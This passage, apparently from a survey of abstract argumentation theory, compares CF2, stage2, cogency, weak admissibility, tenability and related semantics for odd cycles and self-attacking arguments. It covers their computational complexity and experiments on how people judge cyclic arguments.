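|---|---|---|
| c | c attacks it, so we delete it | {c, φ2} |
| b | it survives, because b has defeated c | {b, φ1}, {b, φ2} |
| a | it survives, because we have not accepted c | {a, φ1}, {a, φ2} |

CF2 therefore has five extensions, and neither φ1 nor φ2 is in all of them. Stage2 returns the same five.

With Dan added, CF2 returns the same three extensions as preferred semantics, so again neither colour is justified. The number of witnesses makes no difference, because some maximal conflict-free set always contains Ann's accuser, which rules out φ1, and some other set doesn't, which leaves both colours open.

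When we choose a, no accepted argument attacks c, so c is undecided. Under preferred semantics, an undecided c would rule out φ1, but under CF2, c affects φ1 only if we accept c.

### Dung's semantics as special cases

To get Dung's semantics from the same procedure, we also have to track attacks from undecided arguments. When we reach a component, we delete the arguments that accepted arguments outside it attack, as before. We then mark each remaining argument as *safe* or *exposed*, labels that stand in for Baroni and Giacomin's symbols. An argument is safe if every attacker it has outside the component is itself attacked by an accepted argument. Otherwise it is exposed, and we can't accept it, but it stays in the graph and can still attack its neighbours.

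Baroni and Giacomin then need only a different rule for each semantics:

- For complete semantics, we choose an admissible set of safe arguments that contains every safe argument it defends.
- For preferred semantics, we choose a largest admissible set of safe arguments.
- For grounded semantics, we accept an argument only if it is safe, alone in its component, and doesn't attack itself.

This explains the odd verdict on the car. Under preferred semantics we accept nothing in the three-cycle, which leaves φ1 exposed to c. The only attacker of φ2 is in its own component, so φ2 is the only argument we may choose. We accept it because it defends itself against φ1 by attacking it. Under grounded semantics we accept neither φ1 nor φ2, since they share a component.

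Baroni and colleagues note that stable semantics also fits the scheme. However, it sometimes returns no extension, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and it violates directionality. Semi-stable and stage semantics always return an extension for a finite framework but violate directionality, so no choice of rule in the scheme could produce them.

Baroni and Giacomin also prove that every extension contains the grounded extension as long as the rule accepts a lone argument that nothing attacks. CF2 and stage2 both meet this condition. Under stage semantics, by contrast, we could reject the clinic's records even though nothing attacked them.

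### Three rules that worked less well

Baroni and Giacomin compared CF2 with three other new rules. Two of them, AD1 and AD2, still require admissibility. The third, CF1, requires only conflict-freeness, as CF2 does.

*AD1* follows preferred semantics in a component whose arguments are all safe, and otherwise accepts no arguments in that component. This leaves the colour of the car open, because φ1 is exposed. But AD1 gives the same result as preferred semantics when the whole framework is a single component. In the earlier example where an outside argument φ and Carol's argument c attack each other, φ belongs to the same component as the witnesses, so AD1 returns only {a, φ} and the number of witnesses again affects the result.

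*AD2* also requires that if an argument attacks the chosen set, the set contains all of that argument's attackers. Here c attacks {a, φ}, and c's attackers are φ and b. The set lacks b, so it fails, leaving only the empty set. That solves this problem, but AD2 still has the usual limits of admissibility with plain odd cycles and self-attacks.

*CF1* chooses a maximal conflict-free set from the safe arguments. In the car example it gives four of CF2's five extensions, missing only {a, φ1}. CF1 fails when Bob's self-attacking argument s is the only objection to Ann's testimony. We can't accept s, which leaves Ann's argument open to attack, so we accept nothing.

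CF2 treats safe and exposed arguments alike. When φ and c attack each other, the CF2 extensions are {a, φ}, {b, φ} and {c}, so φ is not justified. CF2 accepts Ann's testimony despite the self-attacking s. The last row of the table gives the verdicts that Baroni and Giacomin wanted.

| Semantics | Is φ2 justified in the car example? | Is φ justified when φ and c attack each other? | Is Ann's testimony justified against s? |
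|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | yes | yes | no |
| AD1 | no | yes | no |
| AD2 | no | no | no |
| CF1 | no | no | no |
| CF2 | no | no | yes |
| Intended verdict | no | no | yes |

### The six-cycle

CF2 has a problem of its own with long even cycles. Suppose six witnesses form a cycle in which a attacks b, b attacks c, and so on until f attacks a. The framework is a single component, so the CF2 extensions are its maximal conflict-free sets:

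- {a, c, e} and {b, d, f}, which are also the stable extensions
- {a, d}, {b, e} and {c, f}

The set {a, d} is maximal because each of the other four arguments is next to a or d. But it is a strange position, because we accept d even though c attacks d and a defeats c's only attacker, b. By ordinary standards, we should accept c and reject d.

The problem doesn't arise in a plain four-cycle, because every maximal conflict-free set there is stable. It gets worse in longer cycles. An eight-cycle has ten CF2 extensions and a ten-cycle has seventeen, but each has only two stable extensions.

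The extra extensions don't change any verdicts in the bare six-cycle, where every argument belongs to some extension and none belongs to all, but they can change the verdicts on other arguments. Suppose c and f both attack y, and y attacks x. Each stable extension contains c or f, so y is always rejected and x is justified. Under CF2 we can choose {a, d}, which leaves y unopposed, so x is no longer justified. CF2 loses this conclusion in a framework that needed no repair, since it has no odd cycles and stable and preferred semantics agree about it.

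Stage2 avoids this because the range of {a, d} is only {a, b, d, e}, while {a, c, e} covers all six arguments. In this and every other plain even cycle, only the two stable extensions have the largest possible range. Dvořák and Gaggl prove that stage2 agrees with stable semantics on every framework whose preferred extensions are all stable, a class that includes every finite framework without odd cycles. For plain odd cycles, stage2 first differs from CF2 at length nine, where it rules out the three sets that take every third argument.

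Stage2 brings back one of the problems that CF2 solved, even though every stage2 extension is also a CF2 extension. When φ and Carol's argument c attack each other, all four arguments are in one component, where {a, φ} is stable. Stage2 therefore returns only {a, φ}, so φ is justified with three witnesses but not with four.

A rule of this kind cannot avoid both problems if it follows stable semantics within every component that has a stable extension. The three-witness component has one stable extension and the four-witness component has two, so their verdicts on φ must differ. People who care most that the verdict not depend on the number of witnesses have a reason to keep CF2, and people who want even cycles left alone have a reason to prefer stage2.

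### Accepting what we cannot defend

The most basic objection to both semantics is that they give up defence. In the car example, the extension {b, φ1} means we believe Bob, who says Carol is unreliable, and we believe Ann that the car was red. But Ann also says Bob is unreliable, and the only person who accuses her is Carol. If Bob's word against Carol is enough for us to believe Ann about the car, it should be enough for us to believe her about Bob.

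Any semantics that accepts an argument in a plain odd cycle must leave out some argument we defend, since accepting everything we defend would eventually produce a conflict. Dvořák and Gaggl settle for a weaker requirement, which CF2 and stage2 meet. We must accept every argument we defend unless it conflicts with something we have accepted.

They also reply that the order of the components "somehow simulates defense". We don't have to answer attacks from within a component, but an accepted argument in an earlier component always defeats its targets. And CF2 does not make us give up any position that we could defend, since Baroni and colleagues report that every preferred extension is part of some CF2 extension. (This isn't true of stage2.)

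How much the loss matters depends on what we use the extensions for. If we only want to know what they all have in common, it does little harm that some are hard to uphold, but it would be a serious fault if someone had to uphold one of them under questioning.

Giving up defence can also cause trouble when we build arguments from a body of information, and Gaggl and Woltran acknowledge that admissibility is crucial in some systems of this kind. In the earlier theft example, stage semantics could accept both that Max was the only thief and that Leo was. CF2 and stage2 avoid this because m′ and l′, which conclude that Leo and Max respectively are innocent, attack each other and form the first component. Choosing either one deletes the opposing witness's claim. But Caminada and colleagues' proof that semi-stable extensions never have contradictory conclusions depends on admissibility, so it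 doesn't cover CF2 or stage2.

### Does CF2 do more than break loops?

Gabbay (2012), in *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics*, agrees that odd cycles need a new treatment but thinks CF2 is "an overkill". His example is a nine-cycle, similar to the six-cycle above. CF2 allows the set that takes every third argument, but he sees no reason to allow it because we can break the loop without it.

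He makes this precise with equations. Each argument has a value between 0 and 1, which is 1 minus the highest value among its attackers, or 1 if it has none. We accept an argument if its value is 1, reject it if its value is 0, and otherwise leave it undecided. In the three-cycle, the only solution gives every argument the value 1/2. To break the cycle, we can set c to 0 and ignore its own equation. Then a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the extension {a}.

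One such intervention is enough for any plain cycle. In the six-cycle, setting f to 0 gives {a, c, e}. To get {a, d}, we would have to set both c and f to 0. One of Gabbay's own semantics allows only the fewest interventions that break the loops. It gives the usual two extensions for a plain even cycle and still gives {a}, {b} and {c} for the three-cycle.

Gabbay also thinks CF2 lacks an independent justification. Conflict-freeness doesn't depend on the direction of an attack, so reversing every arrow in a component would leave its maximal conflict-free sets unchanged. He imagines taking a three-cycle to a judge, where we would hope to hear that one of the arguments isn't serious. A judge who said only that we could accept any one of the three would be listing options we could already see.

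This is hardly a flaw in CF2, because the three-cycle is symmetric and no rule based only on its attacks could single out one argument. The judge in the story must know something that isn't in the graph. Gabbay himself mentions a rule from work on Talmudic logic that uses the order in which people spoke, rejecting whichever argument came last and closed the loop.

His complaint about direction is stronger. He supports it with an example he credits to Caminada, in which we have enough money for two of three items, so buying any two rules out the third. An ordinary framework has no arrow for a joint attack by two arguments, but we can represent one by adding auxiliary arguments. The result is one component of nine arguments, in which no purchase directly attacks another. The set of all three purchases is conflict-free, and no other argument can be added without creating a conflict, so CF2 allows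 us to buy all three.

This is a clear mistake, and stage2 doesn't make it. If we buy two items and accept the auxiliary arguments that rule out the third, we get a stable extension. The framework has three stable extensions, one for each pair of items, and stage2 returns only those.

In partial support of CF2, Gabbay proves that we can obtain exactly its extensions by working through the components in order and setting every argument outside a maximal conflict-free set to 0. So CF2 is a way of breaking loops after all. But the theorem doesn't justify setting so many arguments to 0 at once, and Gabbay calls this reading of CF2 "forced and not natural".

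### Is every ring a set of alternatives?

The usual justification for choosing arguments from an odd cycle is that its members are alternatives. Gaggl and Woltran describe three agents who disagree in a circle, where we would like to side with at least one of them. Adding a fourth agent to the circle would give us one more to side with, but shouldn't change the situation much.

Arisaka and Dauphin (2018), in *Abstractly Interpreting Argumentation Frameworks for Sharpening Extensions*, doubt that this is always the right reading. In their example, three directors disagree about what their company should focus on. One says organisational structure, because it determines economic conduct. Another says market performance, because it determines structure. The third says economic conduct, because it determines market performance. CF2 lets us accept any one of these arguments, but Arisaka and Dauphin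 see nothing in them that favours one factor over the others.

The directors agree that the company should grow. Arisaka and Dauphin therefore merge the three arguments into a single argument for growth. That argument is enough to reject a colleague's proposal to let the company go bankrupt, so we don't have to accept any of the original three, even provisionally.

Their method gives a different result in another example with the same graph as the getaway car. Two of the arguments in the ring are about bad weather, and the third is that all the employees enjoyed running a marathon that day. After merging the two weather arguments, we may accept the marathon argument. Arisaka and Dauphin conclude that the right semantics depends on the arguments' content as well as on which arguments attack which.

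The usual justification is also doubtful because CF2 makes a difference only when some attacks go one way, and that is where it is least obvious that we are choosing between alternatives. When arguments really are alternatives, like the rival answers about the anonymous letter, they normally attack each other, and preferred semantics already lets us choose any one of them.

Still, some one-way rings consist of alternatives, like the pairs of friends who might share a room, and choosing one pair is sensible there. The witnesses are a harder case, because at most we are choosing between hypotheses about who is reliable, and more than one witness could be unreliable.

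### The cost of computing the extensions

CF2 is no harder to use than stable semantics, and in one respect it is easier. Gaggl and Woltran show how to check a proposed extension without running the whole recursion. We repeatedly delete every argument that the set attacks and that has no remaining path of attacks back to its attacker, until none are left. We then check that the set's members in each remaining component form a maximal conflict-free set. For stage2, this last step requires comparing ranges, which is much harder.

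| Question | Stable | CF2 | Stage2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set an extension? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| Does the argument belong to some extension? | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Does it belong to every extension? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is there a non-empty extension? | NP-complete | quick | quick |

The last question is easy for CF2 and stage2 because the answer is yes unless every argument attacks itself.

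Dvořák and Gaggl show why dividing a framework into components doesn't make stage2 any easier to compute than stage semantics. Any framework becomes a single component if we add a self-attacking argument that attacks every other argument and is attacked by each of them. The addition doesn't change the stage extensions, and because there is only one component, the stage2 extensions are those same stage extensions.

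For both CF2 and stage2, these questions are easy on frameworks without cycles and on frameworks whose arguments can be split into two groups with attacks only between the groups. Frameworks without even-length cycles are easy for semantics based on admissibility but remain hard for CF2 and stage2, because odd cycles also offer choices under these two semantics and the number of combinations can grow just as quickly. A framework can be hard for CF2 even if deleting a single argument would remove all its cycles.

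Another of their results matters to anyone who turns a real dispute into a graph. Under most semantics, some attacks are redundant: we could delete them without changing the extensions, whatever arguments people add later. CF2 and stage2 have no redundant attacks, so a mistake about any attack could change the extensions, even if only after people add more arguments.

### Frameworks with infinitely many arguments

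In a finite framework, each round of the procedure leaves fewer arguments, so the procedure must end. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)*, start from Baumann and Spanring's discovery that it may never end when there are infinitely many arguments. In Baumann and Spanring's example, accepting b₁ deletes a₁, which separates b₂ from the rest. Accepting b₂ then deletes a₂, and so on. The procedure never reaches a single remaining component, so the definitions of CF2 and stage2 don't determine whether the set of all the b's is an extension.

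Andrews and San Mauro propose two repairs. One continues the procedure beyond infinitely many rounds, using ordinal numbers to count them. This makes the set of all the b's an extension and agrees with the original definitions wherever they give an answer.

The other repair is to divide the framework into components only once. This gives two semantics, *cf1.5* and *stg1.5*, which can differ from the originals even in finite frameworks. In the barman and waitress example, choosing b deletes c and leaves d attacking e. Under CF2 we then divide again and must accept d. Under cf1.5 we still treat d and e as one group, whose maximal conflict-free sets are {d} and {e}, so {b, e} is also an extension. This means we may believe Eve even though Dan has discredited her and nobody has answered him. Under stg1.5 we must still accept d, because {d} has the larger range.

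None of the versions satisfies directionality in every infinite framework. The earlier framework, in which each numbered argument attacks all those with lower numbers, has no extension under any version. Suppose we add two arguments, x and y, that attack each other, and x also attacks every numbered argument. Choosing y leaves the numbered arguments without an extension, so the only extension of the whole framework is {x}. Directionality requires y to be an option too, because nothing outside the pair attacks x or y.

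Andrews and San Mauro prove that when every argument has only finitely many attackers, cf1.5 and stg1.5 always have an extension and satisfy directionality. Even under this condition, the continued version of stage2 can have no extension, and they leave open whether the continued version of CF2 always has one.

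## Cogency and weak admissibility: ignoring attackers that cannot be accepted

Admissibility requires us to answer every attack on our position, including attacks from arguments that nobody could accept, while CF2 lets us leave attacks from within the same component unanswered, even when they come from good arguments. Cogency and weak admissibility are compromises that require a defence only against attackers that someone could accept, though they differ over which attackers those are.

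### Comparing two positions at a time

Bodanza and Tohmé (2009) proposed cogency in *Two approaches to the problems of self-attacking arguments and general odd-length cycles* and later developed it with Guillermo Simari. We compare two sets of arguments and ignore the rest of the framework. A set E is *at least as cogent as* a set D if E is admissible in the framework that contains only the members of E and D. E is *strictly more cogent* than D if E is at least as cogent as D but D is not at least as cogent as E. A set is *cogent* if no other set is strictly more cogent.

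Bob's self-attacking objection s attacks Ann's argument b about the red car. No set containing s is conflict-free, so no such set can be more cogent than {b}. No other set is more cogent than {b} either, so we accept {b}. If the attacker were instead an ordinary argument t, {t} would be strictly more cogent than {b}.

Andrews and colleagues use a simpler test, which they credit to Blümel and Ulbricht. A conflict-free set is cogent exactly when it attacks every one of its attackers that isn't self-attacking. If it doesn't attack one such attacker, y, then {y} is strictly more cogent than the set. If the only attackers it doesn't attack are self-attacking, the set is still cogent, because no conflict-free set can contain them.

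The cogent sets are therefore exactly the sets that are admissible after we delete all self-attacking arguments. Longer odd cycles remain unresolved under cogency. In the three-cycle of a, b and c, for example, only the empty set is cogent.

In this cycle, {a} is more cogent than {b}, {b} more cogent than {c}, and {c} more cogent than {a}. A weaker notion, *cyclic cogency*, allows a set to have a more cogent rival if a chain of sets, each more cogent than the last, leads from that rival back to the set. {a} qualifies because {b} is more cogent than its rival {c}, and {a} is more cogent than {b}. {b} and {c} qualify in the same way.

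### The reduct and weak admissibility

Baumann and colleagues use one recursive test for both self-attackers and longer odd cycles. The *reduct* of a framework by a set E is what remains after we remove E and everything E attacks, which leaves the arguments whose status is still open once we accept E.

A conflict-free set E is admissible exactly when the reduct contains no attacker of E. It is *weakly admissible* when no attacker of E belongs to a weakly admissible set of the reduct, so attackers may remain in the reduct if they cannot be accepted there.

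The definition is recursive, but the recursion always ends in a finite framework. The empty set has no attackers, so it satisfies the definition immediately, and removing any other set leaves a smaller framework.

In the earlier example with s and b, we test {b} by removing b, which leaves a reduct containing only s. No conflict-free set contains s, so the reduct's only weakly admissible set is the empty set. Therefore {b} is weakly admissible.

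To test {a} in the three-cycle, we remove a and b, which leaves a reduct containing only c. Nothing in the reduct attacks c, so {c} is weakly admissible there. Since c attacks a, {a} is not weakly admissible in the full cycle. By symmetry, {b} and {c} also fail in the full cycle, so only the empty set is weakly admissible.

The table adds three more cases. In two of them, x, y and z form a three-cycle in that order and z also attacks b.

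| Framework | Set we test | What remains | Attacker that remains | Can we accept it there? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s attacks itself and b | {b} | s | s | no | passes |
| Three-cycle | {a} | c | c | yes | fails |
| z attacks b | {b} | x, y, z | z | no | passes |
| The same, and an unattacked t attacks y | {b} | t, x, y, z | z | yes, together with t | fails |
| Four-cycle | {a} | c, d | d | no, because c attacks it | passes |

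In the last row, {a} is weakly admissible although it doesn't contain c, which defends a against d. Weakly admissible sets can leave out defenders they rely on, so the largest ones, called the *weakly preferred extensions*, are usually more informative. In the four-cycle, these are {a, c} and {b, d}, as before.

Every admissible set is weakly admissible, but switching to weak admissibility can still stop an argument from being justified. Suppose a barman says that Carol was sober (a) and a waitress says that she was drunk (b). Bob says that neither he nor the barman is a reliable witness, so his argument attacks both itself and a. Under preferred semantics we can't defend the barman against Bob, so {b} is the only extension and we conclude that Carol was drunk. Under weak admissibility and cogency we ignore Bob, so {a} is also an extension and we no longer conclude that Carol was drunk. That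 seems right, because Bob's incoherent objection is no evidence that the waitress is telling the truth.

Baumann and colleagues also define weakly grounded extensions, each of which contains the ordinary grounded extension. A framework can have several, so anyone who uses grounded semantics because it gives a single answer would lose that advantage.

### A ring that attacks one target

Preferred semantics, CF2 and weak admissibility give three different results on a graph from Baroni and Giacomin. Suppose a traffic camera recorded a red car, and φ is the argument, based on this recording, that the getaway car was red. A technician says that the camera was faulty that night, so his argument δ attacks φ. Ann, Bob and Carol each say that the technician never inspected the camera, so their arguments a, b and c all attack δ. Each also accuses one of the others of being unreliable, so a, b and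 c form a three-cycle of attacks.

Under preferred semantics, as before, we accept nothing, because we can't defend any of the witnesses.

Under CF2 we choose one witness. Each witness attacks δ, so we reject δ and accept φ. The extensions are {a, φ}, {b, φ} and {c, φ}, and φ is justified.

Under weak admissibility we can accept δ, because removing δ and φ leaves only the three-cycle, where no argument is acceptable. We can't accept φ alone, because δ remains in the reduct of {φ} and is acceptable there. Adding a witness doesn't help. For example, {a, φ} fails because c attacks a, and removing b and δ along with the set leaves c with no attackers. The only weakly preferred extension is {δ}, so we conclude that the camera was faulty.

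| Semantics | Accepted with three witnesses | Justified with a fourth witness in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | nothing | φ |
| CF2 | φ, in every extension | φ |
| Weakly preferred | δ | φ |

The case for φ is that the witnesses disagree about one another but agree about the technician, so we have to reject his claim whichever of them we believe. We already reason this way when two witnesses contradict each other and both contradict a third person. Baroni, Giacomin and Guida, whom Gabbay quotes, think that "all cycles should be treated equally". Only CF2 gives the same verdict with three and four witnesses. Weak admissibility does worse here than preferred semantics, because adding Dan to the ring reverses its verdict, whereas preferred semantics had no verdict until he was added.

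This case assumes that at least one of the witnesses is reliable. If none of them is, their statements give us no reason to distrust the technician. But the same is true with four witnesses, where all three semantics accept φ. Anyone who rejects CF2's verdict for this reason should be just as uneasy about the last column of the table.

The argument for accepting δ is that nobody can make a defensible case against it, because every witness discredits their only possible defender. If each witness says the next one's statement is *false*, as in Bench-Capon's examples, the ring is a paradox, and a paradox shouldn't count against anyone.

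When the witnesses only question one another's reliability, accepting δ seems overconfident. Three people have separately said that the technician never inspected the camera, and nothing in their dispute casts doubt on that claim. The graph can't show this because it doesn't record that the three attacks on δ make the same point. Weak admissibility is more convincing if a, b and c all come from one person whose story proves inconsistent under questioning.

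We might accept nothing because we have some reason to doubt the technician, but none that we can uphold. When the witnesses are independent, this looks like the safest of the three verdicts. But it lets anyone block a claim by recruiting three people to deny it and accuse one another in a circle. The same tactic would defeat the claim outright under CF2 but fail under weak admissibility.

### Cogent sets are weakly admissible, but not conversely

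Cogency gives the same result as preferred semantics on this ring because no argument in it attacks itself. In 2025 Bodanza proved that every cogent set is weakly admissible, which settled how the two concepts are related in general.

Suppose E is cogent but not weakly admissible. E is conflict-free, so the reduct must have a weakly admissible set D that attacks E. D is conflict-free, and E doesn't attack D because the reduct contains nothing that E attacks. When we consider only the arguments in D and E, D is admissible and E isn't. D is therefore strictly more cogent than E, which contradicts the assumption.

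The converse fails even in a simple chain where a attacks b and b attacks c. The set {c} is weakly admissible because we can't accept b in the reduct of {c}, where a still attacks b. But {c} isn't cogent, because it loses a direct comparison with {b}, where b attacks c and c doesn't attack back. The largest set is {a, c} under both notions.

Cogency and weak admissibility can also disagree about the largest sets. In Bodanza's other example, one member of a three-cycle attacks an outside argument d. The set {d} is then a largest weakly admissible set, but it isn't cogent. Cogency is stricter, and weak admissibility allows extra sets because it also takes into account arguments outside the two positions being compared.

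### Weak admissibility in assumption-based argumentation

*Assumption-based argumentation* starts from assumptions and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Each assumption has a contrary, and a set of assumptions attacks an assumption if the rules derive that assumption's contrary from the set. In the *flat* version, the rules never derive one assumption from others. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Berthold, Blümel and Rapberger, 2025) drops this restriction, so anyone who accepts some assumptions must also accept every assumption that follows from them.

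Some properties still hold. Every admissible set is weakly admissible, and we can build up a position in stages. If we accept a weakly admissible set and then a weakly admissible set of its reduct, their union is weakly admissible.

Other properties fail:

- *Deleting self-attackers can change the result.* Suppose the only assumption attacks itself but follows from the rules alone. We have to accept it and we can't, so there is no weakly admissible set at all. If we delete it, the empty set becomes weakly admissible again.
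- *A set may be unable to take in an assumption that it defends.* Suppose nothing attacks a or b, but together they imply e, which attacks itself. {a} is weakly admissible and defends b, but we can't accept a and b together.
- *A largest weakly admissible set need not be weakly complete*, meaning that it can leave out assumptions that it defends.

Most of these failures are not specific to weak admissibility. For example, ordinary admissible sets can also fail to exist in this setting, or be unable to add the assumptions they defend. The change in how self-attackers behave is sensible, although it affects the main advantage of weak admissibility. A self-attacking assumption still can't harm the assumptions it attacks, but it now counts against those that imply it. Pollock wanted much the same in the pink elephant example, where he objected to accepting the premises while ignoring what follows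 from them.

Berthold and colleagues tried to repair the other failures by letting a set leave out an implied assumption that it can't defend. This works well for strong admissibility but not for weak admissibility. Suppose d implies c, b attacks c, and a attacks b. The set {d} may leave out c, because it can't defend c against b. In the reduct we may then accept a. But {a, d} does defend c, so it can no longer leave c out, and the two steps don't combine into an acceptable position. Weak admissibility uses the reduct to determine which attackers to ignore, so results from the reduct need to hold in the whole framework.

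### Tenability: a different answer for each opponent

Admissibility, cogency and weak admissibility all require a single position that answers every attack that counts. Andrews and colleagues think this is too demanding when the attacks contradict one another.

In their example, Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leaving the library by the west exit at the time, and Mr. Green says he saw her leaving by the east exit. Their arguments attack hers and each other. Mrs. White says Mustard and Professor Plum were with her in the lounge all evening, which discredits Mustard. Plum says Green and White were with him in the study, which discredits Green. White and Plum contradict each other, so Scarlett can't rely on both.

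Scarlett has a good answer to each accuser separately, but no conflict-free set that includes her argument answers both. The two preferred extensions, one with Mustard and Plum and the other with Green and White, both reject her claim, and weak admissibility rules it out too.

Andrews and colleagues turn this observation into a game. The proponent starts with the position in dispute. Both players then take turns adding arguments to their own conflict-free sets, and neither may withdraw anything. The opponent must always present an attack that the proponent hasn't yet countered, and the proponent must counter every attack from the opponent's set. A player who can't move loses. There are three versions:

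- *Static tenability* allows only one attack and one reply.
- *Strong tenability* uses the full game, but the opponent doesn't have to defend the arguments he puts forward.
- *Tenability* also requires the opponent to counter the proponent's attacks.

A position is tenable in the relevant sense if the proponent can win however the opponent plays. Strong tenability implies tenability, which implies static tenability, but neither implication holds in reverse.

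Scarlett's claim passes all three tests. If the opponent cites Mustard, she cites White. The opponent can't then switch to Green, because Green contradicts Mustard. Passing the tests doesn't mean we should believe her. Andrews and colleagues say they are modelling plausibility rather than proof, and two accusers who disagree about the exit may still be right that she was there.

In the camera example, φ is tenable and δ is not. If the opponent attacks φ by citing the technician, the proponent replies with Ann. Only Carol discredits Ann, but Carol also says the technician never inspected the camera, so an opponent who relies on him can't call her. For the same reason, someone who defends δ has no reply once the opponent cites Ann. Tenability agrees with CF2 about the camera without treating any of the witnesses as credible, since Ann's argument is not tenable by itself.

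Limiting each player to one new argument per turn can also affect tenability, though Andrews and colleagues prove that it doesn't affect strong tenability. In one of their examples, the opponent wins by presenting two arguments together but loses if he has to present them one at a time, because he then has to keep defending the one he starts with.

### Stopping doubt from spreading

In an ordinary complete labelling, we can't accept an argument b if one of its attackers is undecided. *Non-Admissibility in Abstract Argumentation* (Dvořák, Rienstra and colleagues, 2022) compares several proposals that let us accept b anyway. This is called *undecidedness blocking* because it stops the attacker's undecided status from spreading to b.

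In Dondio and Longo's version, we reject an argument exactly when we accept one of its attackers, and we may leave an argument undecided only if one of its attackers is undecided. An argument with an undecided attacker but no accepted one can therefore be either accepted or undecided.

This leaves too much choice about where the doubt stops. Suppose s attacks itself and b, and b attacks c. We can accept b and reject c, but we can also leave b undecided and accept c. The second option is odd, because b's only attacker is s, which cannot be accepted. Working through the framework one component at a time rules out this option, because we then have to stop the doubt at the earliest opportunity and accept b.

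Dauphin, Rienstra and van der Torre's *qualified* rule instead treats an undecided argument as rejected when it attacks a later component. Suppose a and b attack each other and both attack c. If we are undecided between a and b, this rule lets us accept c, even though accepting either a or b would defeat it. Their *semi-qualified* rule avoids this problem by treating an undecided argument as rejected only if no other labelling accepts it.

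Dvořák and colleagues add *loop semantics*, under which an argument can be undecided only if it is part of a loop of undecided arguments, so undecided status can't spread from a cycle to arguments outside it. Loop semantics applies Dondio and Longo's rules one component at a time and also requires every undecided argument to attack an undecided argument.

In the camera example, the qualified, semi-qualified and loop versions all agree with weak admissibility. The three witnesses are undecided, but their doubt stops at δ, so we accept δ and reject φ. Dondio and Longo's original version instead lets us stop the doubt at either δ or φ, so it has one preferred extension for each choice.

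### The cost of the recursion

Checking whether a set is admissible is quick, but checking whether it is weakly admissible can take a very long search, because we have to show that no weakly admissible set of its reduct contains an attacker of the original set. To check whether a set in the reduct is weakly admissible, we have to search that set's own reduct in the same way, and so on. Each reduct is smaller than the one before, but there can be almost as many levels as arguments.

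The problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory, but computer scientists believe that it is harder than NP-complete and even Π₂ᴾ-complete problems. Dvořák and colleagues compare the preferred versions of these semantics:

| Question | Preferred | Weakly preferred | Dondio and Longo | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set an extension? | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete | quick | in coNP |
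| Does the argument belong to some extension? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | quick | NP-complete |
| Does it belong to every extension? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete | in Π₂ᴾ |

Dondio and Longo's version takes so little computation because we don't have to search for defenders. To see whether some extension accepts an argument, we accept it, reject everything it attacks, and accept whatever now has only rejected attackers. We repeat this until nothing changes. The answer is yes unless we have to both accept and reject the same argument.

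Cogency is computationally no harder than admissibility, since we can delete the self-attackers first. Tenability and strong tenability are PSPACE-complete, like weak admissibility, while static tenability is Π₂ᴾ-complete.

With infinitely many arguments, the recursion behind weak admissibility may never end. Andrews and colleagues show this with a framework in which each numbered argument attacks all those with lower numbers. To test whether we can accept argument 0, we remove it and ask which of the remaining arguments we can accept. But those form a copy of the original framework, so we have to answer the same question again, and so on forever.

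## How people judge cyclic arguments, and the SCF2 semantics

In the traffic camera example, we accept nothing under preferred semantics, the recording under CF2, and the technician's claim under weak admissibility. Specialists usually argue about such cases from their own intuitions. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010), Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues proposed studying how other people judge them. Their experiments included no odd cycles, but Marcos Cramer and Mathieu Guillaume later ran two that did.

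### Do readers see the intended attacks?

Rahwan and colleagues gave people short chains of arguments in which each argument attacked the one before it. In one chain, the first argument is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working, the second is that the battery works because a garage replaced it today, and the third is that the garage was closed. People's confidence in the first argument generally fell when they read the second and recovered when they read the third, as we would expect from all the standard semantics.

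That expectation assumes that each attack runs one way, but a reader could equally take a dead battery as a reason to doubt that anyone replaced it. Cramer and Guillaume, in *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, tested how people see such conflicts. They showed pairs of arguments to 27 students, who marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided". They counted an attack as one-way if a student accepted one argument and rejected the other, and as mutual if the student was undecided about both. They also asked 14 specialists in argumentation theory to mark the attacks directly.

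| How one argument attacks the other | Students: one-way | Students: mutual | Specialists: one-way | Specialists: mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contradicts a premise | 16% | 69% | 42% | 52% |
| It contradicts the conclusion and cites newer research | 56% | 38% | 36% | 57% |
| It contradicts the conclusion and is more specific | 65% | 20% | 60% | 24% |
| It calls the source untrustworthy | 77% | 4% | 65% | under 1% |

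The battery arguments belong in the top row, where most students saw a mutual attack. If a attacks b and b attacks c, we accept a and c under all the semantics. But if both attacks are mutual, {a, c} and {b} are both preferred extensions and no argument is justified. So Rahwan and colleagues may have tested a different graph from the one they intended.

### The camera graph

For their own experiment, Cramer and Guillaume chose texts whose attacks most people in these checks had understood as intended. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment in full. The 130 participants, all students in Luxembourg, worked in groups of three to five. A chain of three arguments was judged by 45 of them. Another 60 judged a graph in which two arguments attack each other and both attack a third, which attacks a fourth. The remaining 25 judged a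 graph with the same shape as the camera example, but with arguments about scientific publications.

Each student drew the attacks alone, agreed on a drawing with the group, and then drew them again alone. The students then followed the same three stages to mark each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided". The researchers matched "accept" to arguments that were justified, "reject" to arguments attacked by every extension, and "undecided" to all others. CF2 correctly predicted 72.4% of the final individual answers, preferred semantics 68.0% and grounded semantics 49.2%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

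On these graphs, CF2 and preferred semantics disagree only about the arguments in the positions of φ (the recording) and δ (the technician's claim). The 25 students gave 50 answers about these two:

| Answer | Semantics that predicts it | Before discussion | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept φ or reject δ | CF2 | 20 | 28 |
| Undecided | Preferred | 11 | 6 |
| Reject φ or accept δ | Weakly preferred | 19 | 16 |

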